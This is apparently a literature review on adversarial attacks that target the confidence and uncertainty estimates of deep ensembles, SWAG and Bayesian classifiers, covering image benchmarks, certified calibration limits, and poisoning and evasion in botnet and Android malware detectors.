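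FGSM left the CIFAR-10 scores between 73 and 78 but sometimes lowered scores sharply on other datasets. On FashionMNIST, the score for function-space variational inference fell from 76.8 to 28.9. A single step can therefore be enough to cause a large drop when the attacker targets the uncertainty directly.

### How far this carries over to deep ensembles and SWAG

The four methods scored above did not include deep ensembles or SWAG. But the attacks need only an averaged prediction and its gradient, not Bayesian inference, and both methods provide these. Whether the attacks would work as well depends on how differently each method's members respond to the same altered image.

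The case for expecting uncertainty to fall under a white-box PGD attack is stronger for SWAG, although no one has tested it. SWAG samples around one solution, as dropout and ordinary variational inference do, and those methods failed badly in every PGD test. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute SWAG's limits in detecting unfamiliar inputs to this reliance on one solution. SWAG does fit correlations between weights, which the simpler variational method ignores. But those correlations come from SGD's movement around the same solution, so they probably wouldn't produce strong disagreement on images that PGD had optimised against the averaged prediction. MultiSWAG closes much of the gap to deep ensembles on ordinary tests of uncertainty, so it is more likely to behave like them.

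The inference is weaker for deep ensembles. Their members occupy separate basins, and Wilson and Izmailov found that their predictions are closer to HMC's than a variational method's are, so HMC's scores may be the better guide. If a deep ensemble behaved like HMC, its uncertainty would keep some value on MNIST and roughly none on FashionMNIST. It might also do worse than HMC, because an attacker has to fool only five networks instead of 100 posterior samples, and because HMC was tested on far smaller networks than most people use.

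The transfer experiments by Gubri and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty would fail to rise, since attacks built on five networks usually fooled a separately trained sixth. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2022 attack by Zeng and colleagues that broke the ability of deep ensembles to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but this is a slightly different case because the attack targeted the uncertainty.

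Deep ensembles handle natural shift well, but results for function-space variational inference suggest that this may not protect them from attack. Feng and colleagues chose that method for its strong uncertainty estimates on ordinary and unfamiliar data, yet it had the lowest MNIST score of all under PGD+. They suggest that it resisted strong attacks better than the other two approximations on 18-layer networks, but on CIFAR-10 under PGD+ the three scores were within half a point of one another.

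An attacker with less access to the model may be easier to catch. Feng and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and they list attacks transferred from other models as an open question. Disagreement within an ensemble is most likely to help against an attacker who has only one substitute network.

### Newer detectors

Some newer work on uncertainty still reports only accuracy under attack. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, ran FGSM and ten-step PGD against an ordinary network, a Bayesian network, a model labelled as an ensemble, and a random-set network, which assigns belief to sets of classes as well as single ones. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the results were:

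| Limit per pixel | Ordinary | Bayesian | Ensemble | Random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| 0.005 | 23.8% | 6.3% | 34.0% | 60.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 60.0% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 60.0% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 60.0% |

The ensemble had a small advantage over the ordinary network at the smallest limits, but none by 0.03, just under 8/255. The random-set network looks far more robust, and its accuracy barely changes when the limit grows tenfold. Manchingal explains that the network's loss and gradient are zero on the images it classifies with confidence, so PGD leaves those images unchanged. Other changes within the limit may still fool the network, so a transferred or gradient-free attack would be a fairer test.

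A different approach is to look for attacks in groups of inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a stored set of clean images and tests whether the two could come from the same source. The method combines two measurements and uses the internal features of a single network, so it does not rely on disagreement among ensemble members.

The first is how widely the features are spread. The spread of a set is one minus the average similarity between the features of pairs of images, where identical features have a similarity of 1. If the average similarity is 0.6 among clean images and 0.8 in the new batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2, and the test uses the squared difference, 0.04. Because the difference is squared, the test can flag a batch for being too uniform as well as too varied. This is an advantage over an ordinary uncertainty threshold,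 which an attacker can evade by making the network unusually certain.

The second measurement adds random noise to each image several times and records how the features vary together. Adversarial images often lie where small changes have large effects, so their features may respond to the noise differently from those of clean images. To set the alarm threshold, the method repeatedly mixes the clean and new images, splits them at random, and recomputes the combined score. This keeps false alarms on clean batches at about 5%.

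Unlike many earlier detectors, USAD did face an adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues changed PGD so that it raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's score together. The table gives the share of attacked batches that the detector flagged on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a limit of 4/255:

| Images in the batch | Spread alone, PGD | Spread alone, adaptive | USAD, PGD | USAD, adaptive |
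|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 32.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 61.4% | 100% | 100% |

The spread measurement was perfect against ordinary PGD but nearly useless with ten images when the attack was designed to evade it. A deep ensemble's uncertainty could fail in the same way, so a good result against a label-only attack isn't enough. The combined test was much more robust, probably because it is hard to make an adversarial image both effective and stable under noise. These results are encouraging, but they come from an attack created by the test's own designers.

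USAD can't replace a per-image uncertainty score, because it doesn't identify which images in a batch are adversarial. It may also raise an alarm when harmless changes, such as new lighting, alter the features. An attacker's images are also harder to detect when they are mixed with those of ordinary users. Under plain PGD, the detector flagged every batch of ten attacked images, but only 35% of batches that combined ten attacked images with 40 clean ones.

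## What happens when the attacker targets the confidence itself?

An attacker can leave every predicted label unchanged and still make a deep ensemble more confident in its mistakes than in its right answers. Averaging several networks helps against tiny changes to the image, but most of the benefit disappears once each pixel can move by a little more than one of its 255 steps. Attacks that try to change the label often allow eight steps. Researchers have tested deep ensembles against attacks on confidence, but apparently not SWAG.

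### Reversing the order of confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv called their 2021 method the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). For each image, the attacker takes four steps:

1. Ask the target model for its predicted label ŷ, and check whether it is right.
2. Compute how the confidence in ŷ changes with each pixel, using the target itself (white-box) or a substitute (black-box).
3. Move every pixel by ε, in the direction that lowers the confidence if ŷ is right and raises it if ŷ is wrong.
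4. If the target's label has changed, halve ε and start again from the original image. If the label still changes after 15 attempts, leave the image as it was.

In symbols,

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ p(ŷ | x)) if ŷ is right

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ p(ŷ | x)) if ŷ is wrong

The fourth step keeps accuracy the same. ACE can also use smaller changes than a label attack, because no image has to cross a decision boundary. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.80 in one right answer and 0.70 in one wrong answer. Lowering the first and raising the second by a little over 0.05 each reverses their order, whereas changing the first image's predicted label requires lowering its confidence by more than 0.30.

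The attacker has to know which predictions are right. This may be difficult on a large scale, although the attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. Some attackers don't need labels. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower its confidence in every refusal.

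### How much several networks help

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five ResNet50 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the ensemble's averaged probability for its predicted class as the confidence. In the black-box test, the substitute was either a different set of ResNet50s or a mixture of EfficientNet, MobileNet and VGG networks. They also attacked single networks, always with ten ResNet50s as the substitute. The table gives AURC × 1000 for ε = 0.005, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

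| Target | Substitute | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet50s | Same design | 63.8 | 279.1 | 4.4 |
| One ResNet50 | Same design | 69.9 | 436.9 | 6.3 |
| Five ResNet50s | Other designs | 63.8 | 182.1 | 2.9 |
| One EfficientNet-B0 | Other design | 69.1 | 185.1 | 2.7 |
| One DenseNet161 | Other design | 66.8 | 209.8 | 3.1 |
| One VGG16 | Other design | 80.5 | 207.8 | 2.6 |

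The ensemble's accuracy stayed at 77.61% throughout. Ranking its predictions at random would give an AURC of about 224, which is its error rate on this scale. The ensemble's confidence therefore ranked predictions worse than chance when the attacker used a substitute model of the same design, but it still gave some information about which predictions were correct when the substitute had a different design.

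Comparing the ensemble's 182.1 with the single ResNet50's 436.9 would exaggerate the benefit of averaging, because only the single network faced a substitute of its own design. The ensemble was clearly better when both faced a substitute of their own design. When the substitute had a different design, the ensemble's AURC worsened about as much as the single networks' did. That comparison is rough because the targets also differ in design, but it gives no sign that averaging adds protection against such an attacker.

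The white-box results show how the benefit depends on the size of the change. The last column is the AURC if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one, which for an error rate e is e · (1 − log e):

| ResNet50s in the ensemble | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| 3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
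| 5 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that larger ensembles resist the attack better, and this is clearly true at ε = 0.0005, where the AURC roughly doubled for an ensemble of ten networks and nearly quadrupled for a single network. But 0.0005 is only an eighth of the step between adjacent pixel values, so saving the image with whole pixel values would erase the attack. A change of 0.005 is about 1.3 steps and would survive.

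At ε = 0.005, the AURC worsened about eightfold for every ensemble size. The single network reached 95% of the worst possible value and the ensemble of ten reached 92%, so the scores were too close to the limit for the equal ratios to show that all sizes resist equally well. Adding members helped slightly, but not enough to make the confidence usable. Under the same attack on an EfficientNet-B0, a user who accepted only the most confident 20% of predictions would have received almost entirely wrong answers.

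ACE takes only one gradient step, so it may understate what an attacker can do. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a version with many steps would be stronger.

### Forcing the members to agree

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, ran white-box attacks with 150 steps. Their attacker only wants to lower uncertainty and doesn't care whether the answer is right, so no true labels are necessary. They compared three objectives:

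- The minimum variance attack reduces the variance of the members' predictions.
- The auto-target attack pushes the averaged prediction towards the most probable wrong class.
- The stabilising attack pushes the averaged prediction towards whichever class already leads.

Reducing only the variance between members can leave total uncertainty high, because the members can agree that an image is ambiguous. Making the average confident in one class lowers total uncertainty and also limits how much the members can disagree. Accordingly, the stabilising attack was the most effective of the three against dropout.

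Attacking towards a wrong class is slower, because uncertainty rises as the image approaches the decision boundary and falls only after crossing it. The first misclassified image therefore has high uncertainty, which is a problem for an attacker who keeps it. Ledda and colleagues avoided this by saving the image with the lowest uncertainty found so far.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, all three attacks cut the variance of a five-member deep ensemble to around 10⁻⁶. The variance of networks trained with dropout started at a similar level but fell only to around 10⁻⁴. Ledda and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested.

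That ranking matters less than it seems, because the two variances correspond to typical differences between members of 0.001 and 0.01 in probability, and a threshold that accepts most clean images would accept both. The test may also have been harder on the ensemble, because its members are fixed. Dropout draws new networks for each prediction, and some variation remains because the attack was not optimized against them.

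Their test with unfamiliar objects is more informative, because raising confidence in an answer that is already right does no harm. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and altered only the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, the ensemble rejected mostly unfamiliar images. As the limit grew, it began to reject familiar images first. Feng and colleagues later found the same reversal for variational inference and dropout, so an ensemble's separate training runs evidently don't prevent it.

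Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, while Ledda and colleagues found them less robust than dropout. The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons and because Galil and El-Yaniv relied mostly on one-step attacks with very small changes to the input. In their results, the ensemble's advantage shrinks as those changes grow.

### Creating doubt about right answers

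An attacker can also make a model doubt answers that are correct. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, minimise the sum of two cross-entropies, one that favours the true class and one that favours equal probabilities for all K classes:

loss = −log p_y − (λ/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The first term keeps the label right and the second lowers the confidence. At the minimum,

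p_y = (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ), and every other class has probability (λ/K) / (1 + λ)

With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class gets a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.083. The prediction is correct, but any sensible confidence threshold would reject it. A larger λ lowers the confidence further but narrows the gap between the classes, so more predicted labels change by accident. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of a Samoyed correctly with 40.1% confidence. After a change of at most 0.03 per pixel, it still predicted the right breed, but with 2.3% confidence.

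Cheng and colleagues tested only single networks. Their white-box attack produced a gap of about 0.69 between accuracy and confidence on an 18-layer network. Images made on one architecture had almost no such effect on another, whereas ACE did transfer between architectures. This is probably partly because ACE used ten networks as its substitute, and attacks built on several networks generally transfer better. Cheng and colleagues' paper is also an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, including a comparison with an earlier underconfidence attack.

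Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to raise a model's confidence or lower it. Cheng and colleagues found it easier to raise. However, their overconfidence attack was ordinary PGD, which could change the label, while their underconfidence attack had to preserve it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found the opposite in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. They attacked a small network trained on MNIST with variational inference, raising its entropy on digits and lowering it on letters. Raising entropy was easier, and their attack didn't have to preserve the label. Which direction is easier therefore depends partly on what else the attacker must achieve.

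Arce and colleagues' method applies to any model that averages predictions. The attacker chooses a target G\*, such as equal probabilities for every class, and minimises

‖μ(x′) − G\*‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where μ(x′) is the averaged prediction. The gradient is a product of two averages over the networks. Using the same random draws for both would bias the estimate, so the attacker draws a separate sample for each. A second version of the attack matches the whole predictive distribution to a chosen one. On the digits and letters, an overall change of size 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between the two groups.

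They also ran the attack on a deep ensemble, with almost no changes to the algorithm, by treating the ensemble's members as samples from a posterior. They present the result as a single graph, with no numbers or discussion, so it adds little to the comparison between ensembles and other methods.

In regression, creating doubt can be much harder. For the Bayesian linear model in the same study, the predictive variance is

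σ² + xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x

The first term is noise, which is the same for every input. The second is model uncertainty, which shrinks with more training data. With two independent input variables of variance 1 and σ² = 1, the second term is roughly ‖x‖²/(n + 1) for n training examples. To quadruple the total variance, an attacker would have to move the input to about 6 units from the centre of the data when n is 10, and about 55 units when n is 1,000. Arce and colleagues found such attacks generally ineffective on large datasets, except when the input variables were almost copies of each other. A deep ensemble for regression may be more exposed, because its members also predict the noise, and an attacker can look for inputs where they predict more of it.

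### The damage in each direction

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which it would classify 900 correctly, and its threshold normally accepts 800 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Different attacks on its confidence would have these effects:

| Attack | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 20 | 82% | 2.4% |
| Raise confidence in every wrong answer | 800 | 100 | 90% | 11.1% |
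| Lower confidence in half of the accepted right answers | 400 | 20 | 42% | 4.8% |
| Both | 400 | 100 | 50% | 20.0% |

Misplaced trust in a model leads people to act on its wrong answers. Ledda and colleagues describe a tool that counts people in a crowd for the police and reports the uncertainty of its count. The tool may undercount in bad light, and if an attacker hides the uncertainty, the operators lose their reason to disregard the number. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites user studies in which just a few confident mistakes damaged people's trust in a system and their performance when working with it.

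Needless doubt wastes the time of whoever reviews the rejected cases. In the example, the model sends 580 inputs to people instead of 180. A hospital might repeat tests unnecessarily, and a self-driving car might react late to a road sign. The error rate among accepted answers also doubles, even though no additional mistakes get through. If the reviewers respond by loosening the threshold, more mistakes will get through.

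*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) combines the two directions in the uncertainty span, the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach from a given image within the limit. If an image has an entropy of 0.3 nats and the attacker can lower it to 0.05 or raise it to 1.2, the span runs from 0.05 to 1.2. When the system's threshold lies inside that range, the attacker can control whether the system answers.

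### How wrong can calibration become?

Obadinma and colleagues defined four attacks that change a model's confidence but leave its predicted labels unchanged. The first raises the confidence of every prediction, and the second lowers it. The third, like ACE, lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. The fourth moves each prediction towards a random confidence, which does less damage but produces more natural-looking scores. The researchers tested single convolutional and transformer-based networks and found that a few queries were enough to distort confidence badly, even without access to the gradients.

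For a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, the third attack can raise the ECE to at most

q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

because each right answer keeps a confidence of at least 1/K and each wrong one can reach 1. A ten-class model that is right 95% of the time could reach 0.905. Raising all its confidences could produce an ECE of only 0.05, while lowering them all could produce 0.85. Judged by ECE, false trust therefore looks like a minor problem for an accurate model. But if every prediction has a confidence near 1, the user can no longer find the 5% that are wrong.

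Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effects on ordinary single networks. They used a version of ECE whose bins all hold the same number of predictions, and no attack changed a label:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNet, limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Lower confidence in every prediction | 0.119 | 0.252 |
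| Raise confidence in every prediction | 0.052 | 0.237 |
| Lower the probability of the true class | 0.188 | 0.472 |
| Raise the probability of the true class | 0.025 | 0.011 |

Lowering the probability of the true class did the most damage, since it reduces confidence in right answers and tends to increase it in wrong ones. Raising confidence in every prediction produced an error close to the value expected from the argument above. A typical ResNet50 is wrong on about 24% of ImageNet images, so complete confidence would give an ECE of about 0.24. Emde and colleagues also point out that operators who monitor calibration may withdraw a model when its calibration deteriorates, so an attacker could use such inputs to shut down a service.

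### Certified limits

Testing a model against some attacks can't rule out a stronger one, so Emde and colleagues looked for mathematical limits. They start with randomised smoothing, which averages the model's predictions over many copies of an image with random noise added (100,000 copies per image in their tests). For changes to the image up to an overall size R, the method can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that the predicted label stays the same and that the model's confidence stays between limits l and u.

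The worst case for a simplified Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, then follows directly. Every right answer falls to l and every wrong one rises to u:

worst score = (1/N) · [Σ_right (1 − l)² + Σ_wrong u²]

For example, a model might give three right answers, each with confidence 0.8 and limits of 0.7 and 0.9, and one wrong answer with confidence 0.6 and limits of 0.4 and 0.8. Its score would be 0.12 without an attack and 0.2275 in the worst case.

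ECE is harder to limit, because errors within a bin can cancel and an attacker can move the predictions into different bins. Suppose one right and one wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.60. They share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.10. If an attacker lowers the right answer's confidence to 0.59 and raises the wrong one's to 0.61, they land in different bins and the ECE jumps to 0.51. Finding the worst case means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at once. Emde and colleagues solve this only approximately, so the true maximum ECE could be higher than their estimate.

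On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.109 for image changes of size R = 0.05 and 0.564 for R = 1. Spread evenly over an image, these changes shift each pixel value by about 0.2 and 4.6 steps on the 0–255 scale. Further training on inputs that attack calibration lowered the errors to 0.100 and 0.471. The estimates cover only images whose label the method can guarantee. At R = 1, it could guarantee a correct label for only 35% to 38% of images, so the estimates are informative mainly for very small changes.

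*CalCErt* (2026) gives a separate limit for each confidence bin in medical image classification. It estimates how fast a network's confidence can change near each image. For example, if the confidence changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, changing the image by a distance of 0.2 can shift the confidence by at most 0.1. The paper reports informative limits across 220 combinations of task, network and type of change. If the estimated rate is too low, the limit will be too optimistic.

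Both studies certify single networks, but smoothing could extend to deep ensembles. If each of the M members has a guaranteed lower limit lₘ on its probability for a given class, the ensemble's averaged probability for that class can't fall below the average of those limits, (1/M) Σₘ lₘ. Likewise, it can't exceed the average of the members' upper limits. Certifying the ensemble would take M times as much computation as certifying a single network.

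### Checking something other than confidence

A system could test whether its answer stays the same under mild changes to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used small rotations, blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. On clean images, this check was worse than confidence at detecting errors. Under PGD aimed at the label, with a limit of 2/255, it separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who also optimised for stability could evade the check, but then succeeded much less often.

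It isn't clear that this check would catch ACE. Kalita and Singh prove that a change to the image can alter the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where γ is the gap between the two highest scores and Δ is the shift in the scores. ACE widens this gap for wrong answers and narrows it for right ones. Wrong answers might therefore look stable and right ones fragile, unless the blur or compression happens to remove the attack.

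### What to expect from SWAG

Most work on SWAG and attacks, such as *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, uses SWAG to build attacks on other models. The closest evidence on attacks against SWAG's own confidence comes from dropout, which also samples networks around one solution. Galil and El-Yaniv ranked a MobileNetV2's ImageNet predictions by the variance across ten dropout networks, which measures model uncertainty. White-box ACE at ε = 0.005 raised the AURC from 119.5 to 453.2 when it targeted this variance. When it targeted the confidence of the single network with dropout switched off, the AURC rose from 120.4 to 624.3, close to the worst possible value of about 640.

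The equivalent attack on SWAG, aimed at its central SWA network, would need one gradient per attempt instead of thirty. If SWAG's sampled networks respond to small changes in an image much as the central network does, an attack that reverses the central network's confidence ranking would also reverse theirs.

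## What have tests in botnet and malware detection shown?

A botnet is a group of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely, and malware is any software written to do harm. People who run botnets or write malware want to evade detection, so security is a natural place to test measures of uncertainty under attack. The results conflict. One deep ensemble confidently labelled every piece of altered Android malware as safe, while disagreement among the members of another revealed most of the altered apps. The study that compares deep ensembles with stochastic weight averaging on botnet traffic doesn't help explain the difference, because its attack altered training.

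### Poisoning a botnet detector

In *UNBUS*, Taheri (2022) trained two classifiers to separate botnet traffic from benign traffic. Both use long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that reads its input as a sequence, and one adds a convolutional layer before the LSTM. Taheri used 70% of each of two datasets for training. N-BaIoT has 108,623 samples with 115 features each, and IoT-23 has 311,913 samples with ten features each. Taheri describes both datasets as half botnet and half benign.

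The attack selects the 10% of training examples with the highest loss and gives them extra influence. An ordinary example changes the weights by the usual step, and a selected one adds a further term:

ordinary: w ← w − λ ∇L(x, y, w)

selected: w ← w − λ [∇L(x, y, w) + ∇L(w)]

Here λ is the learning rate, and Taheri describes the added term as the total weight change. The attacker must control the training procedure and does not alter the traffic seen after deployment, so this tests poisoning rather than adversarial inputs.

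Accuracy fell to about 30%, and the attacked LSTM scored 28.5% on N-BaIoT. The printed algorithm doesn't explain the drop. The selected examples keep their features and correct labels, and extra training on them wouldn't normally make a two-class detector less accurate than random guessing.

The defence scores every training example with four measures of uncertainty, including entropy and mutual information, and retrains on the least uncertain 90%. Taheri reasons that poisoned examples are usually among the most uncertain. However, the printed pseudocode appears to retrain on the most uncertain 10% instead, because it repeatedly adds the most uncertain remaining example to the retraining set.

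Even the version of the defence described in the text could fail to remove the examples used in the attack, because the attack selects examples with high loss and the defence removes those with high uncertainty. An example that the network confidently misclassifies has a high loss but low entropy, so the attack would select it and the defence would keep it.

The table gives accuracy in percent on clean training, after the attack, and after the defence. The equations for "stochastic weight averaging" are the SWAG-Diagonal equations, so the last column gives results for sampled networks rather than a single SWA network.

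| Classifier and data | One network | Deep ensemble | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, N-BaIoT | 98.56 / 28.46 / 62.54 | 98.73 / 28.63 / 63.01 | 98.56 / 28.37 / 62.69 |
| LSTM, IoT-23 | 98.32 / 31.03 / 73.56 | 98.32 / 31.18 / 73.74 | 98.29 / 31.03 / 73.61 |
| Convolutional LSTM, N-BaIoT | 99.02 / 30.76 / 71.94 | 99.17 / 31.06 / 73.02 | 98.74 / 30.79 / 71.82 |
| Convolutional LSTM, IoT-23 | 99.21 / 32.29 / 76.40 | 99.37 / 33.24 / 77.09 | 99.08 / 32.16 / 76.83 |

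The ensemble beat weight averaging in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points, and neither method prevented the collapse. Taheri takes this close agreement as evidence that the results are reliable. The agreement does suggest that averaging can't repair poisoned training. But these accuracies don't show whether wrong answers had lower confidence than right ones. Networks with the same poisoned training could reach similar accuracy even if their confidence was misleading.

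A malware classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable its confidence scores are. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested ten Android malware classifiers and four versions of a rejection method on apps that changed naturally over 30 months. They ranked the confidence scores by excess area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which subtracts the best AURC possible at the same accuracy. The method with the highest F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, never had the most reliable confidence scores. For most of the classifiers, rejecting the least confident predictions lowered the F1 score on the rest.

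Taheri's figures are also inconsistent. After the attack, the LSTM on N-BaIoT had a precision of 48.93% (the share of its alarms that were right) and a recall of 39.22% (the share of botnet samples it caught). If both figures refer to the botnet class and half of the samples are botnet, then out of 100 samples the detector catches 19.6 of the 50 botnet samples and raises 40.1 alarms. That means 20.5 alarms are false and the other 29.5 benign samples are correctly cleared, so its accuracy is about 49%, not the reported 28.46%. On IoT-23, the same classifier's figures after the attack would require 68 false alarms from only 50 benign samples.

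Other readings of the numbers don't make them consistent. If precision and recall were averages over the two classes, recall on balanced data would equal accuracy, and it doesn't. An unbalanced test set doesn't explain the numbers either, because the clean and defended results on N-BaIoT fit a set with about 94% botnet samples, while the attacked result fits one with about 70%. Both the size of the attack's effect and its meaning for uncertainty are therefore in doubt.

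### Keeping poisoned data away from some members

A deep ensemble has little built-in protection against poisoning because every member trains on all the data. If an attacker adds three examples to the training set of a 50-member ensemble, all 50 members learn from them. If each member trained on a separate fiftieth of the data, the three examples could affect at most three members.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, use this separation to protect conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. That guarantee can fail if an attacker alters the training or calibration data. The method combines classifiers trained on separate parts of the training data and builds several prediction sets, each calibrated on a separate part of the calibration data. In image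 classification, this gave strong reliability while keeping the sets useful. However, each network trains on far fewer examples, which is why bagging hurts deep ensembles on clean data.

In a backdoor attack, the poisoning has an effect only when a chosen pattern appears. Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, inserted such a pattern into training images, so that the network misclassified test images with the pattern but stayed accurate on clean ones. They used the uncertainty of Bayesian networks trained with variational inference to tell the patterned test images from the clean ones. This might be harder with a deep ensemble, because its members would all learn the pattern.

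### What limits a change to a program or to traffic?

Image attacks cap the change to each pixel so that people won't notice it. Malware doesn't have to look unchanged, but it does have to keep working. Let Φ be the procedure that turns a program z into features. The attacker's problem is then

maximise L(θ, Φ(T(z)), y) over changes T that keep the program working

Many Android detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a permission or calls a certain function. A limit of 8/255, which is common for pixel changes in image attacks, is meaningless for such features, so researchers usually limit the number of features an attacker can flip. Adding features is fairly easy, because the attacker can insert function calls that never run or pieces of code from harmless apps. Removing a permission that the malware needs would break it. *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial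 Malware For Free* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many apps altered in an earlier study crashed. The attacker also can't follow a gradient through the step that turns an app into features, so even after finding the ideal features, the attacker must still find a working program that has them.

These rules make some small changes impossible and allow some very large ones. An app with 50 features present might gain 90 more and still run. Only some of the feature changes within a given limit therefore correspond to working programs. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (2023) concludes that a detector robust to every feature change within the limit is also robust to the realistic ones. But a detector that fails against altered features may still catch the programs an attacker can actually build.

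Traffic features are often summaries, such as the number of packets and their average size. Sending extra packets changes several of them together, so an attacker who adjusts each feature independently may produce values that no real traffic could have. If each of d features can change by at most ε, the largest possible change has a Euclidean length of ε√d, which grows with the number of features. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, note that the same cap of 0.02 permits a change about 1.57 times as large with 190 features as with 77.

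They use this to explain why an ordinary ensemble's accuracy under attack was 80.7% on a dataset with 77 features and 52.9% on one with 190. Halving the cap on the larger dataset should have more than made up for the extra features, but accuracy was still only 51.5%, so something else must account for most of the difference.

### Ten networks that agreed on the wrong answer

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, tested deep ensembles of ten networks on altered Android apps. They took four detectors that read different features:

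- DeepDrebin uses yes-or-no features from an app's code and its list of permissions.
- MultimodalNN combines five kinds of feature, including permissions and function calls.
- DeepDroid reads the sequence of low-level instructions.
- Droidetec reads sequences of function calls.

Each detector had six versions: an ordinary network, one with temperature scaling, one with dropout, one with variational inference, a deep ensemble, and an ensemble whose members have unequal weights.

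The attacks were black-box and aimed at the label. Li and colleagues trained one substitute network on DeepDrebin's features, with 160 units in each layer where the target had 200. They altered malicious apps to fool the substitute and produced 1,100 altered apps for each of two attacks. One attack combined several gradient methods, and the other, called mimicry, made the malware resemble harmless apps. The table gives accuracy on malware in percent, for one network and then for the deep ensemble:

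| Detector | No attack | Gradient attack | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.1 / 96.0 | 0 / 0 | 66.1 / 64.8 |
| MultimodalNN | 97.8 / 97.5 | 0 / 0 | 87.6 / 88.1 |
| DeepDroid | 91.6 / 92.6 | 85.5 / 90.6 | 86.1 / 89.6 |
| Droidetec | 98.1 / 99.2 | 66.0 / 80.9 | 88.8 / 96.2 |

The gradient attack fooled the DeepDrebin ensemble every time, with a calibration error of 1.000, the largest possible. The ensemble's average negative log-likelihood was 33.22, which is −log₂(10⁻¹⁰), so the software probably replaced any smaller probability with 10⁻¹⁰. If so, the averaged probability of malware was at most 10⁻¹⁰ on practically every app, so none of the ten networks can have given it more than 10⁻⁹. They were wrong, almost certain and in agreement, so no threshold on total or model uncertainty would have caught the apps.

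This is more direct evidence about deep ensembles than the image studies provide, and it is discouraging. The attacker had only one substitute network, which is when disagreement among ensemble members seemed most likely to help. However, the substitute used the same features as the target and nearly the same design, and an attack that only has to keep an app working can make larger changes than one that must stay invisible.

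Ensembles did help DeepDroid and Droidetec. For Droidetec under the gradient attack, the ensemble also cut the calibration error from 0.341 to 0.215. But the attacker had not targeted either detector's features, and Li and colleagues found no effective way to attack these two directly. For these detectors, the altered apps were closer to a natural shift in the data, caused by the side effects of rewriting the code. The gain shows that it helps to use features the attacker hasn't studied, but it doesn't show that averaging helps against an attacker who has studied them.

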